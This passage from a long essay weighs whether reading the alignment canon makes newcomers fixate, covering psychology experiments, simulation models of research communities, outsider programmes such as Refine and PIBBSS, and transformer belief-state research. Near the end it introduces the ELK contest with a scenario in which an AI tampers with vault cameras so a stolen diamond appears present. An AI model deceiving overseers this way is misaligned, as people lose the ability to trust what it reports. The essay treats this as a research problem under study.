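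Another possible remedy is taking a break. Sio and Ormerod (2009) combined earlier studies in *Does Incubation Enhance Problem Solving?* and found that people do better on average after setting a problem aside. The benefit was larger for tasks that require many different ideas than for word or visual puzzles with a single answer.

Wiley's second experiment suggests that breaks may not help people whose fixation comes from their own knowledge. Forty volunteers attempted the word puzzles twice, with the second attempt either straight after the first or after about ten minutes of other tasks. Among people who knew little about baseball, those who had a break solved about 24 per cent of the misleading puzzles they had missed the first time, compared with 9 per cent for those who had no break. Among people who knew more, the figures were about 10 per cent with a break and 21 per cent without one.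 Wiley proposes that people forget a recent hint during a break, but fans recall their baseball knowledge as soon as they see the puzzle again. She suggests that experts should keep working until they have got past their usual ideas.

This is a shaky basis for advice, since the experiment had only about five people in each combination of conditions. The explanation also doesn't fit all of the results. Among people who knew more about baseball and had received no misleading hints, the biggest difference between having a break and not having one was on the neutral puzzles (21 per cent against 56), where baseball knowledge can't have got in the way.

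Bilalić and colleagues quote Thomas Kuhn's view that fundamental inventions almost always come from people who are very young or very new to a field. But their results suggest that more knowledge can protect people from fixating on earlier solutions. They describe two theories of how expertise develops. In one, experts' responses become automatic and so harder to stop. In the other, experts learn to notice finer differences between situations and to connect them with a wider range of responses, which should make them more flexible. The strongest players' greater resistance favours the second theory, at least in chess. Flexible people may also be more likely to become strong players in the first place.

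In design, experience may protect people less, since professional engineers can fixate on examples about as much as students do.

The chess and baseball results would fit together if fixation were worst at a middling level of knowledge. People who have never heard of the smothered mate can't fixate on it, those who know it and little else are likely to play it, and masters know enough other patterns to consider alternatives. In alignment, the riskiest point might come just after an introductory course, when a newcomer knows the standard framing but few of the alternatives. Nobody has tested this with alignment readers. If it is right, someone who has finished the course and worries about fixation would do better to read more.

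### From minutes of exposure to months of reading

In all of these experiments, the participants already understood the problem. Everyone in Luchins's study knew what it meant to measure out 100 units of water. Much of the alignment canon, however, explains what the problem is and why the obvious answers fail. The experiments measure the harm of seeing a solution but not the benefit of understanding the problem.

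These experiments may also not capture the kind of harm that critics of the canon fear most. Turner complains, in discussing reward, that alignment researchers adopted a mistaken picture of what training does, which is a mistake about the question itself. Luchins's participants had no reason to ask whether 100 units was the right target. The experiments show that people can get stuck on a method after a few minutes. People may plausibly also get stuck on a framing after several months, but that claim needs its own evidence.

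The psychologists also knew that a better solution existed, because they had designed the problems to have one. This is a selection effect like the one in the InnoCentive contests. In ordinary work the familiar method is often the best one, and going straight to it saves time. Bilalić and colleagues make this point about chess, where the same habit of attention allows a quick response in familiar positions. To know whether fixation does more harm than good in alignment, we would need to know how often the standard approach is the wrong one.

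The length of the reading could strengthen or weaken the effect. Someone who spends months with the same few framings has far more practice in them than Luchins's participants had with their rule. But they also have time to come across rival views, notice when an approach keeps failing, and return to a problem many times, while a participant in a word-puzzle experiment has only 30 seconds.

For empirical alignment research, the TopCoder contest is a reasonable guide, because entrants worked for days, read real attempts and got a score. It suggests that people should share results early when success can be tested reliably, and keep some teams working separately when it can't. The evidence for conceptual research is less direct, and it is more useful for deciding how to read than whether to read. A course could teach everyone the same statement of the problem, then give each participant a different,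 little-known proposal to study, along with the objections to it. Participants would have less in common to discuss at first, but they would be less likely to finish the course with the same idea.

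## Simulated research communities: how fast newcomers should adopt a field's beliefs

Quickly adopting a field's beliefs may be best for a newcomer's own work, but it leaves the field with one fewer person who might notice where those beliefs are wrong. Researchers can't rerun a whole field to measure this effect, so they have built simulations in which artificial scientists learn from one another. They set the true answer in advance, so they can check how close the group gets to it. These simulations show what could happen in a research community, but not how often it does.

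### March's shared code

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) models an organisation that teaches its members its beliefs. The simulated world has 30 yes-or-no questions, with the right answers set at random. Each of the 50 members starts with a random answer, or no opinion, on each question. March calls the organisation's shared beliefs its "code", which starts empty. In alignment, the code would be the views that newcomers take from the canon.

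Two things happen in each round:

1. Wherever the code has an opinion that differs from a person's, the person switches to the code's answer with probability p₁.
2. People with more right answers than the code form a superior group. If most of them disagree with the code on a question, the code switches to their answer with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)^k, where k is the number who disagree minus the number who agree.

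Nobody in the model ever observes the right answers. People copy the code, and the code changes only to match people.

A version with three people and five questions is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the right answer to every question is yes and some rounds have passed.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | yes | yes | no | no | no | 2 |
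| Ana | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 3 |
| Ben | yes | no | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| Cal | no | no | no | no | yes | 1 |

Ana and Ben form the superior group. They both disagree with the code on question 3, so k is 2, and with p₂ at 0.5 the code has a 75 per cent chance of switching to yes. They disagree with each other on questions 2 and 4, so the code keeps its answers there.

Meanwhile, all three people copy the code's old answers. If p₁ is 0.9, they will probably all end the round with yes, yes, no, no, no. Ben loses his right answer to question 4, and Cal loses his to question 5. A round later, they will probably have copied the new answer to question 3 as well. Everyone then agrees with the code, which is wrong on two questions and can't improve.

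If p₁ is 0.1, Ben will probably keep his answer to question 4 for several rounds. Once he has learned the right answer to question 2, he will have four right answers to the code's three, and the code may copy his answer to question 4. The code won't copy Cal's answer to question 5 until Cal has learned most of the other answers from it.

March ran the full model 80 times for each setting. The final beliefs were more accurate when people adopted the code slowly, and most accurate when the code also changed quickly to match the superior group. At the start, about 17 of the 50 people have the right answer to any given question. If the code is wrong on that question for two rounds, 13 or 14 of them still have it when p₁ is 0.1. When p₁ is 0.9, the chance that any of them still has it is only 15 per cent.

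March measured accuracy after everyone had stopped changing their minds, so this result doesn't account for the time that slow adoption takes. The model also has no separate setting for how much someone reads, so a person who studies the whole canon but is hard to persuade counts as a slow learner. The result therefore supports reading sceptically at least as much as it supports reading less.

### Newcomers who know less but repeat less

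March then let people leave at random and replaced them with recruits who had random beliefs. A moderate amount of turnover made the code more accurate after 20 rounds if people adopted the code quickly, but turnover made it less accurate if they adopted it slowly. The recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, but the code already contained most of what the veterans knew. March warns that choosing recruits whose beliefs resemble the code would greatly reduce the benefit of turnover. An alignment programme that selects applicants for their knowledge of the canon may have this problem.

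Turnover mattered more when the truth could change. March gave each right answer a 2 per cent chance of flipping in every round. Without turnover, the code improved at first, then declined until it was no better than chance, because everyone agreed and nobody was left to correct it. Replacing a tenth of the people each round prevented this. If Turner is right that the canon's account of reward doesn't fit modern training, newcomers who never absorbed that account would be useful in the same way.

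March's recruits are more like novices than outsiders, because their answers are wrong as often as they are right. A statistician who arrives with sound knowledge should help more than these recruits would. But even the statistician couldn't tell March's organisation that it was asking the wrong 30 questions, which is what critics of the canon most hope outsiders will do for alignment.

### Who benefits when some people hold back

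March also compared groups whose members all learned at the same rate with groups that mixed fast learners (p₁ = 0.9) and slow ones (p₁ = 0.1). At the same average learning rate, the mixed groups ended up with more accurate beliefs. This result is the model's best argument for advising some researchers to absorb less of the canon than others.

Slow learners contribute most of the improvement, but fast learners' own knowledge benefits most. March sees no obvious reason for anyone to choose to learn slowly while others learn fast. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025), a review of such models, similarly describes exploration as a public good, which individuals are likely to do too little of because they bear the burden while the whole group benefits. An alignment newcomer who is slow to adopt the field's assumptions may find it harder to get a mentor or a grant. If the field wants a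 few people to do this, funders will probably have to pay them.

A second model in March's paper covers competitions in which only the best performance counts. When there are many competitors, someone with a lower average but more variable results can be more likely to win. Suppose the quality of ideas from newcomers who haven't read the canon follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that reading it raises the mean to 0.3 but lowers the standard deviation to 0.8. A reader's idea is then more likely to score above 1 (19 per cent against 16), but a non-reader's idea is nearly four times as likely to score above 3.

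The physicist Michael Polanyi thought something like this had happened to him. March quotes him as believing that he would never have conceived one of his theories if he had known more of the physics of the time, and that his ignorance of "powerful, false objections" had protected it. But we don't hear from physicists who kept a bad theory because they didn't know the objections to it. The pivot data are also evidence against a benefit from ignorance, because the most cited papers tended to be close to their authors' earlier work. Those authors had probably read widely in their own fields, so reading can't always prevent the best results as it does in the invented example.

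### Zollman's two treatments

In March's model, people copy beliefs. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) instead simulates researchers who run experiments, and varies how many colleagues' results they see. Each researcher chooses between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse, and uses whichever they think is better. Using the old treatment reveals nothing about the new one, so if everybody goes back to the old one, they never find out whether the new one was better.

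Zollman's example has four researchers, who give the new treatment a 33, 49, 51 and 66 per cent chance of being better. Only the last two, C and D, test it. It really is better, but both get mildly discouraging results, of a kind that has a 40 per cent chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 60 per cent chance if it is worse. Each such result multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. D started with odds of 0.66/0.34 = 1.94, so

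- after seeing only their own result, D has odds of 1.29, a probability of 56 per cent
- after seeing C's result too, D has odds of 0.86, a probability of 46 per cent

If all four share results, D gives up along with the others, and the group permanently loses the better treatment. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. If D hadn't heard about C's result, D would have tested the treatment again and might have found the mistake.

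In 10,000 simulations of each arrangement, groups in which everyone saw all the results settled sooner but were less often right than groups in which researchers saw only their two neighbours' results. Zollman then tested every possible arrangement of up to six people and found the same trade-off. When only one person was still trying the new treatment, fully connected groups of six were almost three times as likely to abandon it by the next round as groups in the most reliable arrangement.

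In the model, the only lasting mistake is dropping a good new idea. If the new treatment is worse, its users keep getting poor results and eventually give it up.

### How narrow the effect is

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings. Zollman had given the old treatment a success rate of 50 per cent and the new one 50.1 per cent. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials a round, the advantage of limited communication fell below two percentage points when the new treatment's rate was 51 per cent, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent.

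A standard sample-size calculation helps to explain this. To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing the new treatment from the old, an experimenter needs about two million trials if the new treatment's success rate is 50.1 per cent, 20,000 if it is 51 per cent and 3,100 if it is 52.5 per cent. At 52.5 per cent, four researchers collect enough data in a single round, so the group is unlikely to be misled for long.

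Limited communication helped only when the treatments were hard to tell apart, the group was small and each round produced little data. It was also very slow in large groups. With 100 researchers at Zollman's original setting, fully connected groups were right 99.12 per cent of the time and took 20 rounds on average. Groups whose members shared results only with neighbours were always right but took 1,977 rounds. Waiting nearly 100 times as long would prevent about one mistake in every 114 decisions.

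A 2016 preprint by Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner called reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation". The published version says only that the results should somewhat lower confidence that less communication helps. Rosenstock and colleagues never found that more communication helped in Zollman's model, but it did in a related model where researchers often tried both options anyway.

Later work mostly agrees that the difficulty of the problem matters. Pöyhönen (2017) used a different kind of model, in which scientists search a landscape of possible approaches, and found that diversity and social learning helped only on sufficiently difficult problems. In his review, Zollman agrees that diversity matters little on easy problems. He also cites several laboratory experiments in which groups sometimes performed better when members could see less of one another's attempts.

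A field can also preserve diversity without keeping people ignorant. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest having more stubborn or exploratory researchers, or requiring more data before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, likewise treat reduced communication as only one of several ways to avoid settling too soon. But Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that while either limited information or extreme initial beliefs can keep people working on different theories for long enough, a group with both never agrees. Newcomers who avoid the canon and also refuse to give up their first idea would have both.

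### When nobody can easily tell who is right

March's code changes to match people whose beliefs are in fact more accurate than its own, although nobody in the model can see the truth. Scientists in a real field have to guess who those people are. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, built a model in which such guesses can go wrong. Their artificial scientists collect data, fit small neural networks to the data as their theories, and copy parts of one another's theories. The artificial scientists can judge a theory only by how well it fits the data they have gathered, but Louis and Dubova can also test it against the rest of the simulated world.

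The simulated scientists consistently overestimated their own theories, especially on complex problems. When they favored copying the theories that looked most successful, they discarded poor explanations efficiently but considered a narrower range and failed to find better ones. When they adjusted their copying to make their theories look as good as possible, the theories became worse. A newcomer to alignment who starts with the most upvoted essays is also copying apparent success, and has even less data to check it against.

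But considering colleagues' beliefs can help. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated scientists comparing two theories of burning. In one theory, burning releases a substance called phlogiston, and in the other, it takes up oxygen. Eight scientists measured the gas taken up, for which both theories started with the same prediction, and eight measured the change in mass, which favoured oxygen. When the two groups shared only what each theory predicted, the gas group came to favour phlogiston, but when they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups favoured oxygen.

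An alignment newcomer who studies an argument but ignores how confident experienced researchers are in it could make the same mistake as the scientists who measured gas. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the researchers' confidence comes from evidence the newcomer hasn't seen. That may be true of a researcher who has run dozens of experiments, but it is less clear for one whose confidence comes from the same essays the newcomer is reading.

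### Which alignment work the models resemble

Empirical alignment research fits Zollman's model fairly well. Suppose two teams try a new way of detecting deception in language models and get disappointing results on a few small models. If everyone reads both papers right away and drops the method, the field may lose something useful. A newcomer who hadn't read them might try the method again and get a better result. Because experiments are noisy, the repeat would add useful data. The newcomer would do just as well to read both papers and repeat the experiment deliberately, knowing which conditions to change. When a method's advantage is large, or many teams are testing it, Rosenstock and colleagues' results suggest that full sharing saves time without reducing accuracy.

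Repetition is much less useful in conceptual alignment research. If another newcomer independently proposes an off switch, the proposal has the same flaw. The repeat helps only if the original refutation was wrong, as Polanyi thought the objections to his theory were. Neither March's model nor Zollman's includes the time that experienced researchers spend explaining old flaws, so both understate the downside of reading less in conceptual work. Researchers in Zollman's model also give up bad ideas after a run of poor results, which bad ideas in conceptual work don't produce.

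The simulated researchers in Zollman's model don't argue with one another either. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) finds only "a very limited notion" of argument in models of this type. Zollman's review describes a model by Borg and colleagues in which researchers do exchange arguments. Whether communication helped depended partly on whether they were willing to share criticisms of their own current position. If the same is true in alignment, what canonical authors say about the weaknesses of their proposals may matter as much as how many newcomers read those proposals.

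In March's model, as in conceptual research, nobody can check beliefs directly against reality. But the model also assumes that the field can identify people whose beliefs are more accurate than its shared ones. If alignment researchers instead defer to whoever is most admired, slow learners would still preserve unusual ideas, but nothing would ensure that the good ones spread. Paying a few people to develop their own views before they absorb the canon therefore makes more sense where somebody can eventually test those views. They would still have to read the canon later, because a field is unlikely to listen to someone like Cal, who is right about one thing and wrong about most of what the field already knows.

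## Refine, PIBBSS and other programmes that brought outsiders into alignment

Alignment organisations have tried to recruit people who think differently, usually paying them for a few months, giving them some reading and introducing them to established researchers. Two of these programmes, Refine and PIBBSS, ran in the summer of 2022. Refine's organiser looked for people with unusual minds and tried not to pass on the field's assumptions to them. PIBBSS's organisers recruited researchers from other disciplines and taught them about alignment before they started.

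### Shimi's case for radically different agendas

Adam Shimi ran Refine at Conjecture, an alignment company in London, and the Long-Term Future Fund paid for it. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), he argued that no existing approach looked likely to solve alignment. He also argued from the history of science that answers to hard questions tend to come from many partial views, which somebody may later combine, and rarely from one genius. He concluded that the field needed more conceptual researchers working from very different angles.

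Shimi thought the usual training made it hard for newcomers to explore very different approaches. Most programmes paired each newcomer with an established conceptual researcher, and newcomers picked up the mentor's "ontological commitments", or basic assumptions about what the problem consists of. This is the same worry about fixation, except that the assumptions come from mentors instead of texts.

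He also blamed the lack of feedback available to people starting alone, and some mistaken beliefs about what a conceptual researcher needs, including the belief that newcomers must know all the earlier literature. Shimi replied that alignment had more breadth than depth, so knowing a few key ideas mattered more than knowing everything. This is a good argument against reading about each approach in detail, though someone who wants a radically different agenda still needs to know roughly what the existing ones are.

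Before the programme, participants discussed five forum posts by Andrew Critch, John Wentworth, Evan Hubinger, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, which gave different views of alignment. In its original call for participants, Conjecture planned to spend the first month on existing approaches and the assumptions behind them. The later plan had only two weeks of teaching, one of them on the history and philosophy of science.

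For the other ten weeks, participants proposed ideas and discussed each one's assumptions, merits and failings with Shimi. They then either developed the idea further or wrote it up and started on another. Shimi was the only mentor, so all five participants got most of their feedback from him, but he hoped that a generalist would pass on fewer assumptions than a specialist.

### None out of five

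Shimi wanted participants to become researchers with "their own radically different agendas", like Wentworth or Christiano. A few weeks after the programme ended, he wrote in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* that none of the five had done so. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found an opportunity to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

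Five people are too few to show much. Even if each had a 10 per cent chance of producing a radically new agenda, which would be an excellent rate, a group of five would produce none 59 per cent of the time.

Refine also hardly tested outsiders. Shimi had advertised it on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, the communities that many alignment researchers already came from. He later saw that this could never have brought in a linguist or a sociologist. While recruiting, he had said that experience with alignment might even be a drawback if it came with overly strong assumptions. But two of the five participants were already deeply involved in alignment, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and only one was relatively new to it.

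He also criticised his own teaching, which had mostly covered two of his own concepts and feedback on participants' ideas. He now thought that people needed exercises, an early attempt to find holes in existing accounts of alignment, and "a sweeping tour of the state of the art" to produce worthwhile conceptual research quickly. All five participants understood the problem well by the end, but he thought he would have spent less effort translating their ideas into a form relevant to alignment if they had understood it sooner.

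The organiser who had tried hardest to keep newcomers free of the field's assumptions decided that they should have learned more about the field at the start. This is only one organiser's opinion of one group, but it is somewhat stronger evidence because it goes against what he had hoped to show. It is also compatible with his original argument, because a tour of many rival approaches is less likely to fix newcomers on one of them than three months with a single mentor.

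Others in the field have judged Refine more kindly. They point out that even a perfectly run programme would rarely produce a new direction, that the most common kind of success is a variation on an existing approach, and that three months was too short. The participants wrote about 25 posts for the Alignment Forum, and all said Refine had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Several alignment researchers also told Shimi that participants understood the problem deeply by the end, though some had been working on it before they arrived.

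An easier standard would be whether established researchers think participants are on the way to something promising. This is fairer to a short programme, but a programme could meet it with good variations on existing approaches, without producing the variety Shimi wanted.

Shimi didn't run a second group. He had come to think that creating new researchers left the hardest questions to the next generation, and he preferred to work on them himself.

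### Researchers from other fields at PIBBSS

PIBBSS originally stood for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. Its founders believed that people who study brains, ecosystems or economies know things about complex and intelligent behaviour that alignment researchers don't. For its first summer fellowship, in 2022, PIBBSS chose 20 fellows from 121 applicants. The fellows came from fields including physics, neuroscience, philosophy, biology, chemistry and economics, and worked with 14 mentors from alignment for 12 weeks.

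Six of the fellows had almost no earlier exposure to alignment, ten knew of it but not of its technical debates, and only four had technical exposure. All of them could join a six-week reading group on AI risk before the fellowship began. At a retreat near Oxford early in the summer, the organisers added introductory talks on AI risk, information theory and reinforcement learning.

PIBBSS fellows got more introductory reading than Refine's participants, most of whom already knew the field. But the two groups also differed in background, supervision and aims, and neither programme gave different amounts of reading to similar people. Comparing their results therefore can't show what effect the reading had.

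PIBBSS's organisers estimated that six to ten of the 20 fellows made interesting progress on promising research. They also thought the fellowship had made a significant difference to 12 fellows, many of whom had known little about AI risk. Of the ten mentors who answered a survey, six said the fellowship had been a better use of their time than what they would otherwise have done, and two said it had been equally good. The organisers were less satisfied with how much the fellows had published, and thought that some had favoured formal papers, which take longer to write than forum posts, because of their academic careers.

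According to the organisers, about half of the 18 projects were on agent foundations, complex systems or digital minds, and roughly half of those gained momentum. Another five were on the foundations of aligning current machine learning systems. The organisers said these had more trouble, and the ones that succeeded tended to have fellows who already knew machine learning.

The organisers attribute this to shared vocabulary. A decision theorist or cognitive scientist already asks questions much like those in agent foundations. An evolutionary biologist who wants to explain how a neural network develops first has to work out which parts of evolution have a counterpart in training, and nobody has done this in much detail.

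If they are right, these fellows mainly lacked knowledge of machine learning, which they wouldn't have learned by reading more forum classics. But the conceptual projects may instead have looked better because an experiment can visibly fail within 12 weeks, while a conceptual argument can seem promising simply because nobody has found the flaw in it yet.

Fellows with little research experience found the summer harder and would have benefited from more structure. The organisers said they would be less likely to accept people without graduate-level experience in future. This doesn't suggest that novices would do well in such programmes, and there were also few novices in the InnoCentive contests.

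PIBBSS could have learned more about whether its fellowship helped by tracking the applicants it turned down. It interviewed about 40 applicants in 2022, so around 20 came close to a place without getting one. If ten of the fellows and six of these applicants were doing promising alignment research two years later, that would be some evidence that the fellowship had helped. But chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five, so PIBBSS would need to combine data from several years.

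### From new perspectives to interpretability

PIBBSS has run the fellowship every year since. In 2024 it attracted more senior fellows, and its organisers credited them with more sophisticated and complete research. According to PIBBSS, one mentor described a result as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp". This is good work for a newcomer to mechanistic interpretability, but that subfield is already established, and PIBBSS was also founded to find neglected ideas.

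The organisers said they would try to rebalance the research directions in later years. In the forum post *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), a donor who worked at the training programme MATS also expressed concern that PIBBSS might be moving towards mainstream interpretability. PIBBSS's former leader replied that its research priorities had indeed been changing since the summer of 2023, though she thought discussing concrete examples might resolve part of the disagreement. Similar programmes may face the same pressure, because mentors and funders can judge an interpretability paper more easily than an unfamiliar framing.

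The organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but its fellowship is still called PIBBSS. The 2025 fellowship added a track on cooperation between AI systems. A group met in London in summer 2026, and another, of about 20 researchers, is due to start in Cape Town in November. In 2022 PIBBSS struggled to attract people from law, political theory and other theoretical social sciences. It now invites applications from linguistics, media studies and the humanities, as well as the sciences.

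PIBBSS reports more than 73 alumni and says some have gone to Anthropic, Google, the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and Harvard, among other places. These jobs suggest that outsiders can learn skills the field values. They are weaker evidence that outsiders bring new ideas, and the list leaves out fellows who returned to their old subjects.

### A theory of prediction meets the transformer

Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, and Paul Riechers, a theoretical physicist, produced the best-documented success connected with these programmes. They used computational mechanics, a branch of physics about the limits of prediction, to study transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models.

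They asked what a network has to keep track of in order to predict text well. Computational mechanics gives an answer for any process that moves between hidden states and produces a symbol at each step. Even an observer who knows exactly how the process works must still infer which state it is in. After seeing a symbol x, the observer should revise their beliefs according to

new belief in state j ∝ Σ (old belief in state i) × Pr(x, j | i)

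where the sum runs over all states i, and Pr(x, j | i) is the chance that a process in state i produces x and moves to j. The new beliefs are then scaled to add up to 1.

A simple example is a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit forever. Its three states are "about to produce the fixed 0", "about to produce the fixed 1" and "about to produce a random digit". An observer who has seen nothing gives each state a probability of one third. Suppose the first digit is a 1. It was either the fixed 1, which has weight 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, or the random digit, which has weight 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the observer should now give probability 2/3 to a random digit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. The same calculation gives the other rows.

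| Digits seen | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random digit is next | Chance that the next digit is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 33% | 33% |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

Three of these rows give the same forecast for the next digit but different forecasts for the one after. Computational mechanics implies that a language model should preserve the difference between those rows, even though developers train it to predict only the next symbol, because the difference affects later predictions.

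Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, using a process with three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about which state the process is in consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For this process, the theory predicts that the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

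The team trained a small transformer on the process's output and recorded its residual stream, a list of 64 numbers at each position that every layer adds to. They then used linear regression to estimate the three correct probabilities from those numbers, and the resulting points formed the predicted fractal.

A flexible enough method might find a pattern that isn't there, so the team ran several checks. The fractal appeared gradually during training and remained when they fitted the regression on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which inputs went with which points, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle.

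The result is well supported for tiny processes, but these are far simpler than what a model with a vocabulary of more than 50,000 symbols has to predict. In an earlier forum post with the same title, Shai acknowledged that the team had found the right beliefs in the network but hadn't tested whether it updated them in the way the theory describes. A commenter who didn't know computational mechanics asked, in ordinary statistical terms, whether the finding was that the network keeps track of the probability of each hidden state, and was told that this was a fair summary. Someone without the physics might therefore have thought to look for those probabilities, but the physics supplied the exact shape to look for and a reason to expect it in any good predictor.

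Shai and colleagues presented the paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in December 2024. By then, Shai and Riechers had founded Simplex, an organisation that applies the theory to AI safety. ML Anthology's page *Riechers, Paul M* lists a follow-up at another leading conference in 2025. Shimi had hoped for new lines of research like this one, with their own methods, though its value for making AI safe is still mostly unproven.

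### How much of the canon the two outsiders needed

In episode 36 of his podcast on AI safety research, Filan (2024) asked Shai and Riechers how they had entered the field. Riechers had a doctorate in computational mechanics. Shai had come across the theory about eight years earlier but had never found a way to use it in his experiments on rats.

Both knew the theory long before they applied it to transformers. At first they thought it wouldn't work, because the theory is about processes that unfold over time and a transformer has none of the internal loops they associated with such processes. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, one of Refine's five participants, contacted Riechers unprompted and told him that computational mechanics was the answer to AI safety, and Riechers explained why it wasn't. After more conversations, Riechers realised that a transformer's beliefs could change as it moved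 through a text, even without loops.

Outsiders can therefore also be fixated on what their own field's tools are for. Gietelink Oldenziel knew less about computational mechanics than Riechers, which may have helped him suggest something that an expert had ruled out. But Riechers needed his expertise to see what was right about the suggestion.

Neither Shai nor Riechers mentions studying the alignment canon when describing how they entered the field. Riechers describes learning how transformers work, first from Shai and then from people at MATS. Their question also drew little on the forum classics, since machine learning researchers were already arguing about whether language models contain a model of the world. Shai and Riechers may still have read some of the canon. At least one of their co-authors knew the field, because Gietelink Oldenziel had spent three months discussing it at Refine.

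Their case fits the earlier suggestion that outsiders do best when they bring a method they already know to people who don't know it. It also shows that outsiders may need a lot of help to do this. Besides the introduction, they had a grant to begin the work, advice from interpretability researchers, and a co-author, Sarah Marzen, who also worked on computational mechanics.

PIBBSS became involved fairly late. Shai was a research affiliate there, a role separate from the summer fellowship, and the project had started before he joined. Riechers was at MATS for part of the work, and MATS lists the paper under his name on its website. Refine could also claim some credit because one of its participants brought Shai and Riechers together, though he might have done so without the programme. If all three programmes counted this paper, readers could mistake one success for three.

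### MATS and the risk of having a mentor

MATS is the sort of programme Shimi was trying to improve on. Each participant works with an established mentor, usually on that mentor's research agenda, and Shimi called this an "accelerated PhD". In the post about PIBBSS, the donor described MATS similarly, saying that it chose people to suit its mentors' preferences and that its ten weeks were much shorter than the one to two years needed to develop someone who could start a new line of research.

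But Riechers found MATS useful for a very unconventional project. He was already an expert in his own theory when he arrived, and the people around him had the knowledge of machine learning that he lacked. Mentors and colleagues probably have more influence on how a recent graduate frames the problem, because the graduate has no framing of their own yet. If so, Shimi's concern applies more to novices than to experienced outsiders. That would be a problem for his plan, since novices also need the most supervision.

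A proper comparison would follow people with similar backgrounds, some in MATS and others in a programme without specialist mentors, and have experts rate their work without knowing who attended which. A commenter on Shimi's assessment asked whether MATS or similar programmes had published statistics on the conceptual researchers they produced, and Shimi didn't know of any.

### New framings at AFFINE, other disciplines at the Alignment Project

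The organisers of AFFINE, a month-long residential seminar in 2026, share Shimi's view that alignment lacks the right concepts. They think the field hasn't managed to state its central problem, and that short programmes make this worse because newcomers who must show results in a few months have little choice but to work within someone else's framing.

AFFINE's organisers add an argument that Shimi didn't have in 2022. AI systems are quickly getting better at problems with a clear test for success, such as programming and technical mathematics. The organisers expect these systems to be much less reliable at deciding which questions to ask, and so expect progress to depend on people who can do this. The argument would weaken if AI systems also became good at finding new framings, but somebody would still have to judge whether those framings were any good.

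Thirty people attended. Most had a background in science or technology, and their knowledge of alignment varied. The organisers told them not to attempt anything empirical, or anything they could finish in a month. Guests such as Abram Demski gave talks, but participants learned mostly from one another, using an app where they could offer to explain a topic. The organisers were pleased to see participants filling whiteboards instead of writing or reading papers.

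A month later, participants rated their willingness to recommend the seminar at 9.1 out of 10 on average, and its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem at 8.6. The organisers give these numbers little weight. Refine's participants were just as enthusiastic about a programme that its director scored as none out of five, so satisfaction is weak evidence of whether anyone found a new framing. AFFINE has reported no research results, but it didn't ask participants for any, so it can't be judged a failure on the same grounds as Refine.

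The organisers do plan one change that matches Shimi's. The next seminar's curriculum will begin with the hard problems and the obvious weaknesses of existing models, and leave open-ended discussion until later. In both cases, organisers who wanted original thinking decided after their first attempt to begin with more teaching about what the field already knows. They were judging their own programmes, but they had little reason to want this conclusion.

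The UK AI Security Institute took a different approach with the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £15 million announced in July 2025. It pays researchers to work on alignment from within their own fields, without first retraining them as alignment researchers. Its agenda describes open problems under headings such as computational complexity theory, economics and cognitive science, so that specialists can find questions suited to methods they already know.

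The agenda avoids the translation problem that PIBBSS's machine learning projects had. Like an InnoCentive problem statement, it should save a complexity theorist months of reading, but it also passes on the insiders' framing. Shai and Riechers might never have found their project on such a list, because the people who knew transformers didn't know computational mechanics well enough to ask for it.

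## Alignment prize contests and a 2026 comparison of human and AI research ideas

Anyone can enter a prize contest without moving to another city or finding a mentor, so contests can reach people who would never apply to a fellowship such as Refine or PIBBSS. Two contests have invited the public to answer questions from conceptual alignment research. Both gave entrants a written account of the problem, so neither tested people who had read nothing about it.

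### A truthful report on a stolen diamond

In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, offered prizes for ways of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI system to tell people what it knows when they can't check the answer themselves. Holden Karnofsky's *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* illustrates the problem with the example of a diamond in a vault. An AI system runs the vault's defences while people watch through cameras. A robber, or the AI itself, could tamper with the cameras so that the diamond still seems to be there.

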